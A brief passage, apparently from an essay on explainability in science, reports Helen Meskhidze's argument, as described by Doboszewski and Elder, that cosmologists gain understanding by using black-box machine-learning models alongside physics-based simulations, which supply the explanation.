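People sometimes get around the problem by supplying the causal knowledge themselves. Doboszewski and Elder describe an argument by the philosopher Helen Meskhidze that cosmologists gain understanding from machine-learning models partly because they use the models alongside simulations built on known physics. The explanation then comes from the simulations, and the machine-learning model can remain a black box.
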